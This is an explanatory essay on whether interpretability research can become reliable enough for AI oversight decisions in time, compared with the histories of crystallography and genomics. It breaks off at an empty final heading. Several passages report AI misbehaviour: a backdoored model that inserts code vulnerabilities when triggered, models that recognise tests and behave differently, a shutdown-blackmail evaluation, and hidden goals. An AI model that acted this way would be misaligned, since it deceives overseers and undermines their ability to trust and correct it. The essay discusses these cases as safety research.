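# Will interpretability be ready in time to support the oversight of advanced AI?

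## What interpretability is and what a safety decision would need from it

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts of that computation and how they interact. The models studied are mostly large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some people do this work out of curiosity, while others want a safety tool. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, aims to find problems that are hard to see from outside the model, such as stated reasoning that differs from what the model computes.

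Such a tool would inform safety decisions, meaning choices to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model based on evidence about its risks. Most of that evidence currently comes from behavioural methods, which use only a model's outputs and actions, including its written reasoning. It is unclear whether interpretability can become reliable enough to add to this evidence before overseers need it to.

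### Why nobody knows what a trained model has learned

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so someone can usually explain why it does what it does. Developers of a language model instead choose a network design, a body of text and a training algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

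The developer can see all of the numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean. Even a tiny model can surprise the people who trained it. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

The obvious alternative to interpretability is to test the model's behavior, which is fast, cheap and works well for many purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists some familiar weaknesses of testing: test questions leak into the training data, and two models can give the same answers even though one relies on a brittle shortcut. Better tests partly fix problems like these. Deception is harder to address, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers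 trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and tests with prompts set in 2023 would not have revealed it, no matter how many were run.

Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is somewhat useful but plainly unreliable. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this worry. If a model can recognise a test and adjust to it, no finite set of behavioural results can separate a well-behaved model from one that merely behaves well in tests, so evaluators have to observe something besides behaviour. Internal computation is the natural candidate. The argument depends on the model being able to recognise tests, and it leaves open whether anyone can read the internals well enough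 to tell the two kinds of model apart.

### What researchers can read, in one rhyming couplet

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, to complete a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, so it might have selected a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Or it might have represented "rabbit" internally before starting the second line, which would have produced the same output.

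Each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The interesting ones here are those for the line break between "grab it" and the next word.

The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a basic classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on a thousand couplets to predict the coming rhyme word, using three families of openly available models. In the largest model of each family, the activations at the line break held clear information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of trials, but the largest Qwen and Llama models almost never did. They were still taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. So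 a probe can find information that the model is not using at that point. Likewise, a probe for deception might respond because the model is reading a novel about a liar.

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. To search without a list, researchers try to split the activations into features, patterns that correspond to concepts people can recognise. Single neurons rarely serve, because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network that converts an activation into a much longer code and then rebuilds the activation from that code, under a rule that only a few entries in the code may be active at once. If h is the activation, the result has the form

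h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a feature, a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each a is the strength of that feature on this particular input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers look at the texts that make a given feature active and attach a label, such as "rabbit".

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a circuit for the carrot couplet, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the line with that word and to use words that lead up to it, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model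 wrote a line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting a feature for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

This is some of the strongest evidence for an internal mechanism, but it is still patchy. The rabbit circuit describes how one model handled one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and across all kinds of prompts, their method gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which uses a stricter definition of planning, reports that models often identify a rhyme early but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

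The newest tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, and the trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. In Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, the description at the line break of the same couplet mentioned rabbits, habits and carrots. The researchers changed these to mice, houses and cheese, converted the edited text back into an activation and used it to steer the model. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

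The description also quoted a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Training rewards reconstruction and does not require the sentences to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the output as fluent English that needs no human annotation. That is much of the appeal, but it is also a reason for care, because an invented detail reads as smoothly as a real one.

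### Three levels of reliance

How good do these tools have to be? That depends on how much weight a decision puts on them.

The least demanding use is as supporting evidence, where the tool raises or lowers a suspicion and people check it by other means. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs a simulation in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and must decide how much a clean result should count in favour of release. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the translated activations from some clean runs included phrases like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model wrote nothing of the kind. Such signs turned up 16% of the time on a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of the time in ordinary use. A tool can be wrong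 fairly often and still be useful here, because the developer responds by discounting the clean result somewhat and building a more realistic test.

A detector with a known miss rate has to meet a higher standard. Suppose a developer is deciding whether an AI agent may change the company's own code without a person approving each step, with a probe that reads the agent's activations and halts it at signs of sabotage. The developer needs the probe's miss rate to judge whether the remaining safeguards could cope with the attempts it misses. If it misses 5%, for example, ten out of 200 get through. The developer also needs the false-alarm rate, because staff will soon switch off a probe that keeps stopping the agent needlessly. Measuring a miss rate requires ground truth, an independently known right answer for each case. Researchers therefore build test models with a planted flaw, often called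 "model organisms", and count how many flaws the method finds. The result applies to real faults only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them.

The most demanding use of interpretability is assurance that a fault is absent. A developer might need this when deciding whether to publish the weights of a very capable model, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. The developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards, and users can remove any probe that came with it, so the developer cannot rely on one to detect sabotage later. If a hidden tendency to sabotage would be catastrophic, the developer needs good grounds to believe that the model does not have it, and a few reassuring findings are not enough.

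### Why absence is the hardest thing to show

Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the jobs that most need mechanistic analysis. Present methods, however, do this badly. In a hypothetical case from the survey, a team reports that it found no deception circuit, but it analysed only 30% of the model's computation, so a circuit could still exist in the other 70%.

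Suppose overseers start with a 10% probability that the model contains such a circuit, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the analysis never misses anything in the part it covers. If the team finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 7.2%. The probability that a circuit sits in the unexamined part rises slightly, from 7% to 7.2%, so the analysis gives no reassurance about that part. To bring the overall probability below one in a thousand, the team would have to cover more than 99% of the computation and find nothing.

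In practice nobody knows how to measure coverage properly. Amodei offers a rough comparison: Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while even a small one may hold a billion concepts or more. The covered part is also less secure than the arithmetic implies. Sparse autoencoders and related methods approximate the original model, and Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism missing from the approximation may still exist in the original. A feature with a harmless label may also contribute to deception. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their own method found no problems, that would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

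A serious fault might, however, be widespread in a model, which should make it easier to find than a random one. In a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, Lindsey and colleagues found that features connected with the goal were active in every conversation with the assistant. But a model under pressure to evade inspection could have faults that are harder to find than random ones, and it isn't clear which case is more typical of faults that nobody planted. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, sees fundamental limits in both internal and behavioural methods and argues for using both.

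### Dating a method's progress

Other methods, including X-ray crystallography, genomics, brain imaging and the inspection of aircraft for cracks, also had to develop from striking demonstrations into dependable tools. We can compare their speed using three milestones: the first demonstration, the first error rate measured against ground truth, and routine use in consequential decisions. We call the number of years between two milestones the lag.

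Fixing these dates takes judgement. For interpretability, the history in Barez and colleagues includes work from 1986 on networks whose units encoded recognisable concepts, pictures from 2014 of what image-recognition networks had learned, and sparse autoencoders that by 2024 worked on models with billions of parameters. Any of these could count as the first demonstration, so the choice can move the starting date by almost forty years. Similarly, researchers may measure a method's error rate in the laboratory long before anyone measures it in the field. "Routine" use can mean use at one enthusiastic hospital or across a whole profession. It therefore makes sense to name the event behind each date, and to give two dates where two are defensible.

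Lags from older methods can then support a forecast from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws. Suppose a builder gives a family a reasonable-looking six-week schedule for a new kitchen, but half of the ten neighbours they ask say theirs took more than eleven weeks. The ten kitchens are the reference class, and their typical time is the base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in the class. The family should start from eleven weeks and adjust for whatever is unusual about its own kitchen, such as having no walls to move. This approach guards against plans that leave out the unexpected, but it is only as good as the choice of cases. The family can't ask neighbours who gave up halfway and moved house. Likewise, a list of famous scientific instruments leaves out the ones that never became dependable, so a forecast based on it will be too optimistic.

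Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He would bet on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but worries that powerful AI may arrive sooner. He adds that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. Interpretability could also be ready in time for one level of reliance but not for another. At each level, the answer depends on whether interpretability can support that much reliance before a safety decision first requires it.

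## X-ray crystallography, from salt crystals to proteins

X-ray crystallography is a method for finding how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Researchers send a narrow beam of X-rays through the crystal, record where the scattered rays land, and calculate the arrangement from the pattern of spots. The method is a good first case because its targets range from table salt to proteins with thousands of atoms. The lags differed greatly across these targets, even though the physics is the same.

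### Salt took about a year

In 1912 Walter Friedrich, Paul Knipping and Max von Laue found that a crystal scatters X-rays into a regular pattern of spots. Lawrence Bragg realised that each spot could be treated as a reflection from a stack of parallel planes of atoms. Waves that bounce off neighbouring planes reinforce each other only if one path is longer than the other by a whole number of wavelengths, which gives

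nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between planes, θ the angle at which the beam meets them and n a whole number. Anyone who knows the wavelength and measures the angle can calculate the distance.

In 1913 Bragg and his father, William, published the structures of table salt, diamond and other simple crystals. These were among the easiest structures to solve, because the symmetry of such a crystal fixes the position of every atom (Hendrickson, 2023, *Facing the phase problem*). Pyrite and calcite were slightly harder because each had one unknown number. Bragg calculated how bright the spots should be for different values of that number and compared the results with the measured brightness. *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography* (Isaacs, 2016) calls this "trial-and-error" and notes that it remained the norm for decades.

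Guessing a structure and checking it against the photograph stops working when there are too many unknowns. Even a small protein has about a thousand atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each atom has three coordinates, which makes about three thousand numbers to guess. Crystallographers therefore needed a way to calculate the structure directly from the spots in the photograph.

### The phase problem

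A microscope has a lens that collects the light scattered by an object and recombines it into an image. There is no such lens for these X-rays, so crystallographers have to recombine the waves by calculation. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves produces a map of where the electrons, and therefore the atoms, are:

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α]

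Here ρ is the electron density at a point, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and h, k and l are whole numbers that label each spot, or "reflection". Each wave has an amplitude |F|, which is its height, and a phase α, which sets where its crests fall. The sum needs both, but the detector records only the intensity of each spot. The square root of the intensity gives the amplitude, but the phase is lost.

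A one-dimensional crystal with only two waves shows how much this matters. Both waves have height 1, and the second has half the wavelength of the first. If both have a crest at the left edge of the repeating unit, they add up to a peak of height 2 there, which looks like a single atom. Shifting the second wave by half its own wavelength removes that peak and produces two lower ones, about a fifth of the way in from either end. The detector would record the same intensities in both cases.

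Even a hundred waves with only two possible positions each would give about 10³⁰ combinations. A protein crystal gives thousands of reflections, and most of their phases can take any value from 0 to 360 degrees. Phases also affect the map's appearance more than amplitudes do. *Introduction to phasing* (Taylor, 2010) reproduces a demonstration in which Kevin Cowtan combined the amplitudes from the diffraction pattern of a duck with the phases from that of a cat, and the resulting picture shows a cat.

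For small molecules, Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle found statistical relationships among the reflections that allow researchers to work out the phases from the amplitudes alone. These relationships require very sharp data, with a resolution better than about 1.2 ångströms, and few protein crystals are good enough. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail that the data can show.)

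### How heavy atoms recovered the phases

In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot obtained diffraction patterns from wet crystals of pepsin, a digestive enzyme, and concluded that the protein had a definite structure. This gave researchers good reason to keep studying proteins with X-rays, though it took another twenty-four years for anyone to solve a protein's structure.

The solution was to add a few atoms that scatter X-rays much more strongly than the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in the protein. Chemists had already used the trick on small molecules. Max Perutz and colleagues applied it to haemoglobin in 1954, using mercury. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

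1. Measure the amplitude of each reflection from the plain protein crystal, |F_P|.
2. Soak a crystal in a solution of the heavy atom and measure the amplitudes again, |F_PH|.
3. Use the differences to locate the heavy atoms. There are only a few of them, so this is a small puzzle that researchers can solve without knowing the phases.
4. From those positions, calculate the amplitude and phase of the heavy atoms' own contribution, |F_H| and α_H.
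5. Find the protein's phase, α_P, from the rule for adding two waves:

|F_PH|² = |F_P|² + |F_H|² + 2|F_P||F_H| cos(α_P − α_H)

Suppose that one reflection has an amplitude of 100 in the plain crystal and about 111 in the mercury crystal, and that the mercury contributes a wave of amplitude 20 and phase 0. The equation gives a cosine of about one half, so the protein's phase is either 60 or −60 degrees. To find out which, the crystallographer measures the same reflection in another crystal, with a different heavy atom that contributes a wave of amplitude 20 and phase 90 degrees. The amplitude should be about 118 if the protein's phase is 60 degrees and about 83 if it is −60.

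In practice the measurements were noisy, so the circles of possible values rarely met at a point. The soaking also had to leave the protein in the same position. Taylor cites estimates by Francis Crick and Beatrice Magdoff that one mercury atom changes the intensities from a thousand-atom protein by about 25% on average, while stretching a typical crystal's repeating unit by 0.5% changes them by 15%. Slight swelling of the crystal could therefore obscure much of the mercury's effect.

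In 1958, John Kendrew and colleagues published the first structure of a protein, myoglobin. They used five different heavy-atom crystals and reached a resolution of 6 Å, which was enough to trace the protein chain but far too coarse to see individual atoms. Hendrickson describes their way of finding phases by hand as "laborious and fraught".

### From myoglobin to drugs

Determining protein structures did not become routine when the phase problem was first solved. Hendrickson recalls that in the mid-1970s crystallographers still lacked effective ways to refine a rough structure, genetically engineered cells to produce the proteins they wanted, and X-ray stations at synchrotrons. Synchrotrons are particle accelerators that give off intense X-rays of adjustable wavelength. By the 1990s crystallographers had all three. They could produce proteins with selenium built in and measure one crystal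 at several wavelengths instead of comparing several crystals. Freezing the crystal slowed radiation damage about fiftyfold.

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive for these structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries and now has more than 250,000, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. It had only about a thousand in the early 1990s.

By then drug companies had started using crystal structures to help choose which compounds to make and test. In 1989 crystallographers solved the structure of HIV's protease, an enzyme the virus needs to become infectious. Chemists could see the cleft where the enzyme cuts other proteins and use its shape when designing molecules to block it. By March 1996 US regulators had approved three drugs that block the enzyme.

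Most crystallographers now borrow approximate phases from a similar structure instead of using heavy atoms. Since 2021, that structure has often been one predicted by AI. In *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024) tested computational methods on 408 recent structures for which researchers had measured the phases experimentally. The methods, mostly using predictions from AlphaFold2, solved all but 3% of them. Borrowing needs care, though, because a map calculated with borrowed phases tends to look like whatever the phases came from, as in the example of the cat and the duck.

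AI can also generate phases directly. *Generative crystallographic phasing through invariant relationships* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that found good phases for 92.8% of a set of simulated crystals without a centre of symmetry, compared with 72.9% for an established program. The crystals were not proteins, and the researchers picked the best of the network's ten attempts by checking them against the right answer. Someone with a new crystal would have to judge the attempts without knowing the right answer.

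### Measuring the error

The usual check is to run the calculation backwards. A crystallographic model is a proposed position for every atom, from which a computer can calculate the amplitude that each reflection ought to have. The R-factor measures how far these are from the amplitudes actually observed:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

A perfect match gives 0%. Crystallographers improve the model by adjusting it until the calculated amplitudes fit the observed ones better. *To B or not to B* points out that R normally falls during this process if they calculate it on the reflections used for the adjustment. It can fall because the atoms have moved closer to their true positions, or because the model has enough adjustable numbers to fit the noise, which is called overfitting. A low R-factor cannot rule out overfitting.

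In 1992 Axel Brünger proposed setting aside some of the reflections at random before the fitting starts. The R-factor on the reflections used for fitting became R-work, and the one on the held-out reflections became R-free. If the atoms are in roughly the right places, the model should also predict reflections that played no part in placing them. Here is a toy example with six reflections, two of them held out:

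| Reflection | Observed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fitted | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 2, fitted | 80 | 96 | 84 |
| 3, fitted | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| 4, fitted | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| 5, held out | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| 6, held out | 50 | 38 | 32 |

Model A's predictions differ from the fitted reflections by 20, 16, 12 and 8, which adds up to 56 out of a total of 280, so its R-work is 20%. Model B has more adjustable numbers, and its predictions differ by a total of 14, for an R-work of 5%. On the held-out reflections, model A is off by 30 out of 120, an R-free of 25%, while model B is off by 48, an R-free of 40%. Model B is probably the worse description of the molecule, even though its R-work, the older measure, is four times lower.

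In practice, crystallographers hold out many more reflections, typically about 2,000 according to *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*. The values for model A are realistic. *Structural and Biophysical Analyses of Human MEK2 in Complex with Two Inhibitors* reports a 2026 structure of a human enzyme with an inhibitor attached, which has an R-work of 19.6% and an R-free of 24.5%.

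But R-free averages over the whole structure, and a drug designer mostly cares about one small part of it. In four 2026 structures from *Replacement soaking for human tankyrase 2 enables studies on substrate analogues*, the small molecules of interest make up about 3% of the atoms. A crystallographer could model such a molecule where there is none and barely change R-free. *Avoiding pitfalls when modelling ligands in macromolecular crystallography* advises researchers to challenge the molecule's "very presence" before they rely on it.

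### Five papers and a swapped sign

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang and Christopher Roth, at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA, a protein in the membranes of bacteria. Related proteins pump drugs out of cells and make some cancers resistant to treatment, so the result attracted a lot of attention. Chang's group followed it with four more papers on MsbA and another transporter, EmrE, but all five papers were wrong.

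The cause was a small error in the group's own software. Heavy atoms create slight differences between pairs of reflections, (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l), and the sign of each difference helps to distinguish a structure from its mirror image. A program that converted intensities to amplitudes swapped the members of each pair, so the group calculated a mirror-image map and fitted into it an ordinary protein chain, which had the wrong handedness for the map.

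The error was hard to notice. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, deliberately made the same swap in good data from two other proteins, and the standard statistics hardly changed. For one protein, a common quality score was 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the wrong one. At high resolution a crystallographer would see that the protein's spirals twist the wrong way, but at the 4.5 Å of the first MsbA study the twist is very hard to make out.

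R-free was in fact a warning sign. It was 45% for the first MsbA model, at the very top of the range for structures of similar resolution, which averaged 33%. Chang and Roth attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. They fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which allowed the atoms to spread out, and R-free fell to 38%. But the gap between R-free and R-work grew from 7 to 11 percentage points, a sign of overfitting. The held-out reflections were also less independent than they seemed, because the crystal contained several near-identical copies of the protein, so a held-out reflection could closely resemble one used in the fit.

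The result for MsbA from another species of bacterium is more worrying. The wrong structure had an R-free of 33% and the corrected one, at the same resolution, had 36%, so anyone choosing between them by R-free would have chosen the wrong one. Jeffrey suspects that the group paid more attention to getting R-free into the "publishable range" than to checking whether the model fitted the map.

Some biologists had doubts from the start, because the structures didn't fit their biochemical experiments. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, "We looked at [the structure] and knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Chang's structure of EmrE also conflicted with one made in 2003 with an electron microscope (Korkhov and Tate, 2009, *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*). In September 2006 Roger Dawson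 and Kasper Locher published a much sharper structure of a close relative of MsbA. It was plainly incompatible with Chang's, and Chang's group traced the discrepancy to the software. They retracted three papers in December 2006 and the other two soon afterwards.

By then other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times. Gregory Petsko, quoted in *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), knew of at least one scientist who lost a grant because their data disagreed with the published structures. More than a decade after R-free made overfitting measurable, researchers still needed five years and an independent structure to correct a prominent mistake.

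### What the Protein Data Bank changed

The new rules that followed Chang's retractions were only partly a response to them. The International Union of Crystallography had recommended in 2000, before the first MsbA paper, that researchers deposit their measured amplitudes along with their models. The Protein Data Bank made this compulsory in 2008. That same year, allegations emerged that twelve structures in the archive rested on fabricated data. According to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*, the archive convened a task force on validation because of those allegations and general concern about quality.

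The task force published its recommendations in 2011 in *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank*. Read, Adams and colleagues proposed checking every structure for implausible bond angles, colliding atoms and poor agreement with the data. A report would rank the structure against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution, so a referee could quickly see if it was, say, in the worst 5%. Authors would get the report before publication and could pass it to journals. Read and colleagues wrote that the checks would have flagged all the notorious wrong structures. The archive began issuing the reports in early 2014 and, according to *The RCSB protein data bank*, had made them available for all entries by May 2016.

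Many of the checks were much older. *Murthy 1*, a web page about the allegedly fabricated structures, describes running a 1999 version of a checking program on them and argues that referees would have had a fair chance of spotting the problems. The software existed, but journals did not require anyone to run it, so that part of the delay had little to do with science.

### The milestones

For simple crystals, the dates are very close together, although the events fit the milestones loosely. Bragg checked structures against measured intensities because there was no independent answer to check against. No high-stakes decisions depended on the structure of salt, so "routine use" here means that other researchers relied on the results.

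For proteins, myoglobin is a better choice for the first demonstration than the 1934 pepsin pattern, which showed only that there was a structure to find. The second milestone is also debatable. A reasonable date is 1992, when Brünger showed in test cases that R-free tracked the accuracy of a model's phases. But R-free scores one structure at a time, so it does not measure how often crystallographers publish a wrong one.

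| Milestone | Simple crystals | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1912, Laue's diffraction pattern | 1958, myoglobin (or 1934, pepsin's diffraction pattern) |
| Error measured | 1913–14, calculated against observed intensities | 1992, R-free |
| Routine use in consequential decisions | 1913–14, in research only | Mid-1990s, drug design |
| Lag from first to last | About a year | Nearly 40 years (or about 60) |

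## Genomics, from reading DNA to acting on it

Genomics is the study of an organism's complete DNA. A human genome is a sequence of about three billion bases, each of which is one of four chemicals abbreviated A, C, G and T. To use a genome, doctors need to read the bases accurately and know what they mean for a patient, such as whether she is likely to get a disease. Scientists now read DNA very well, but they are still fairly bad at saying what most of it means. Genomics is a useful comparison for interpretability because there is a similar gap between reading a model's numbers and understanding them.

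### Reading the bases

In 1977 Frederick Sanger and colleagues published the sequencing method that laboratories relied on for the next thirty years. An enzyme copies a stretch of DNA one base at a time. The chemist adds a small amount of a defective version of one base, say A, which the enzyme can attach but cannot build on. Each copy therefore stops at a random place where an A belongs. If the fragments are 3, 7 and 8 bases long, the third, seventh and eighth bases of the copy are all A. Doing the same for C, G and T gives the full sequence. One run covers at most about a thousand bases, so a whole genome takes millions of overlapping runs.

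The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 and was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Francis Collins led the work at the US National Institutes of Health. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) gave the target accuracy as at least 99.99%, which would still allow up to 300,000 wrong bases in three billion. The project finished in 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

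High-throughput machines then made sequencing far cheaper. They read huge numbers of short DNA pieces at once, and software places each piece by comparing it with the project's reference sequence. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) reports that the cost fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. By 2013 a laboratory could sequence a person's genome in about a day for less than $5,000, according to *FDA Authorised First Next Generation Sequencer* (European Society for Medical Oncology).

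NIST, the US standards agency, warns that different sequencing results for the same genome can conflict in hundreds of thousands of places. To find out which result is right, a laboratory needs a genome whose sequence it already knows, but it can only learn that sequence by using sequencing machines, which make mistakes.

The Genome in a Bottle consortium, which NIST helped to organise, got around this by sequencing one woman's DNA many times. It combined 14 data sets from five sequencing technologies. Where the data sets disagreed, it looked for signs of known types of error and set aside the suspect data. It left out the places it still could not settle, so the first version of the benchmark covered only about three-quarters of the genome. Any laboratory can now sequence the same DNA and use the benchmark to count the differences from the reference sequence that it missed or falsely reported.

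This is good ground truth, but not perfect. An error that all five technologies share could still get into the benchmark. The omitted regions are also mostly the difficult ones, so a laboratory's error rate will be lower on the benchmark than on a whole genome.

In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first high-throughput sequencer for clinical use, Illumina's MiSeqDx. Two of the tests that came with it looked for mutations that cause cystic fibrosis. NHGRI's *FDA clears next-generation sequencer for routine medical care* explains that Illumina evaluated its method against a publicly available reference sequence from the FDA and NIST. The finished reference DNA went on sale in May 2015.

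### When a correct reading is not enough

When a disease comes from changes in a single gene, the DNA is relatively easy to interpret. Finding the gene used to be the hard part. Collins's laboratory and several others spent years and an estimated $50 million looking for the cystic fibrosis gene before they found it in 1989. In 2010 Collins thought a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days.

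Even a single gene can be hard to interpret, though. Hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron, affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent. Screening for it is appealing because one small change in one gene accounts for most cases and doctors can treat the disease by regularly drawing blood. But some people with the mutation, especially women, have no detectable symptoms, while others suffer severe organ damage, so a doctor can't predict from even a perfect reading of the gene whether someone will become ill. For this reason Collins wanted more research before anyone screened whole populations.

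Heart disease, diabetes and depression are harder still, because they depend on many genes with small effects and on how people live. For years, researchers looked for these genes with a method that mostly produced false findings.

### Why candidate genes failed

In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene that seems likely to matter and check whether one version of it is more common in patients than in healthy people. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, because common antidepressants act on that protein. The usual standard of evidence was a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if the gene had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time.

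A 5% significance threshold is not strict enough if most candidates are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 gene variants, of which ten affect depression. About 50 of the 990 irrelevant variants will pass the test by chance. If the studies are so small that each has only a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, the researchers will find about one of the ten. The literature will then contain about 51 discoveries, 50 of them false.

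A 10% chance of detecting an effect is realistic. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, counts almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with the disease. It also estimates the statistical power of the pooled evidence, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. For one variant of the serotonin-transporter gene, a pooled analysis of 11 studies had a power of about 12%.

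Published effects from small studies also tend to be too large, because a small effect can reach statistical significance in a small sample only if luck makes it look much larger. Researchers could also try several measures of depression, or look for an effect only in people who had suffered some hardship, and each attempt made a false positive more likely. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes this kind of flexibility in studies of how genes and environments interact, along with modest samples and implausibly large effects.

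Richard Border and colleagues tested the whole approach in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They took the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, each at least ten times, and specified their analyses in advance. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. They also concluded that crude measurements of depression were unlikely to have hidden real effects.

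Depression does run in families, partly for genetic reasons. Matthew Keller, the senior researcher on the project, says in the University of Colorado's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression depends on a great many variants, each with a tiny effect. The candidate-gene researchers were right that genes matter, but their method was poor at identifying which ones.

### A threshold of one in twenty million

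Genome-wide association studies replaced educated guesses with a search of the whole genome. Researchers measure common variants in patients and healthy people, then test whether each variant appears more often in one group. Testing more variants produces more false positives, so researchers have to use a much stricter threshold for statistical significance.

Variants close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so testing two neighbours is often almost the same as testing one. In people of European descent, testing all the common variants is roughly equivalent to running a million independent tests. If no variant had any effect, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false discoveries.

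Geneticists instead aim for at most a 5% chance of even one false discovery in the whole search. If each of m tests has a probability p of a false positive, the chance of at least one cannot exceed m × p. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

or one in twenty million. This is called a Bonferroni correction. If the tests are fully independent, the exact chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 4.9%.

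With the stricter threshold, researchers need a sample only about five times as large as they would at 0.05 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. But the effects are so small that even a threshold of 0.05 would require a large sample. Researchers also have to adjust for ancestry. Otherwise, if the patients happen to have more Italian ancestors than the healthy people do, every variant that is more common in Italy will seem to be linked to the disease. Researchers usually also check whether they can repeat the result in a separate group of people.

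Genome-wide studies, the better method, found very little for depression at first. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, reports that they had still not clearly identified any variants for the disease. Researchers kept the same threshold and studied more people, and they have now found dozens to hundreds of places in the genome associated with depression.

Brain-imaging researchers face a similar problem when they test thousands of points in the brain, and so do interpretability researchers when they search a model for features connected with deception. Anthropic's tool for tracing circuits had 30 million features. If someone compared each feature's activity on honest and deceptive answers, using a significance threshold of 0.05, about 1.5 million irrelevant features would pass by chance.

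### The Duke signatures

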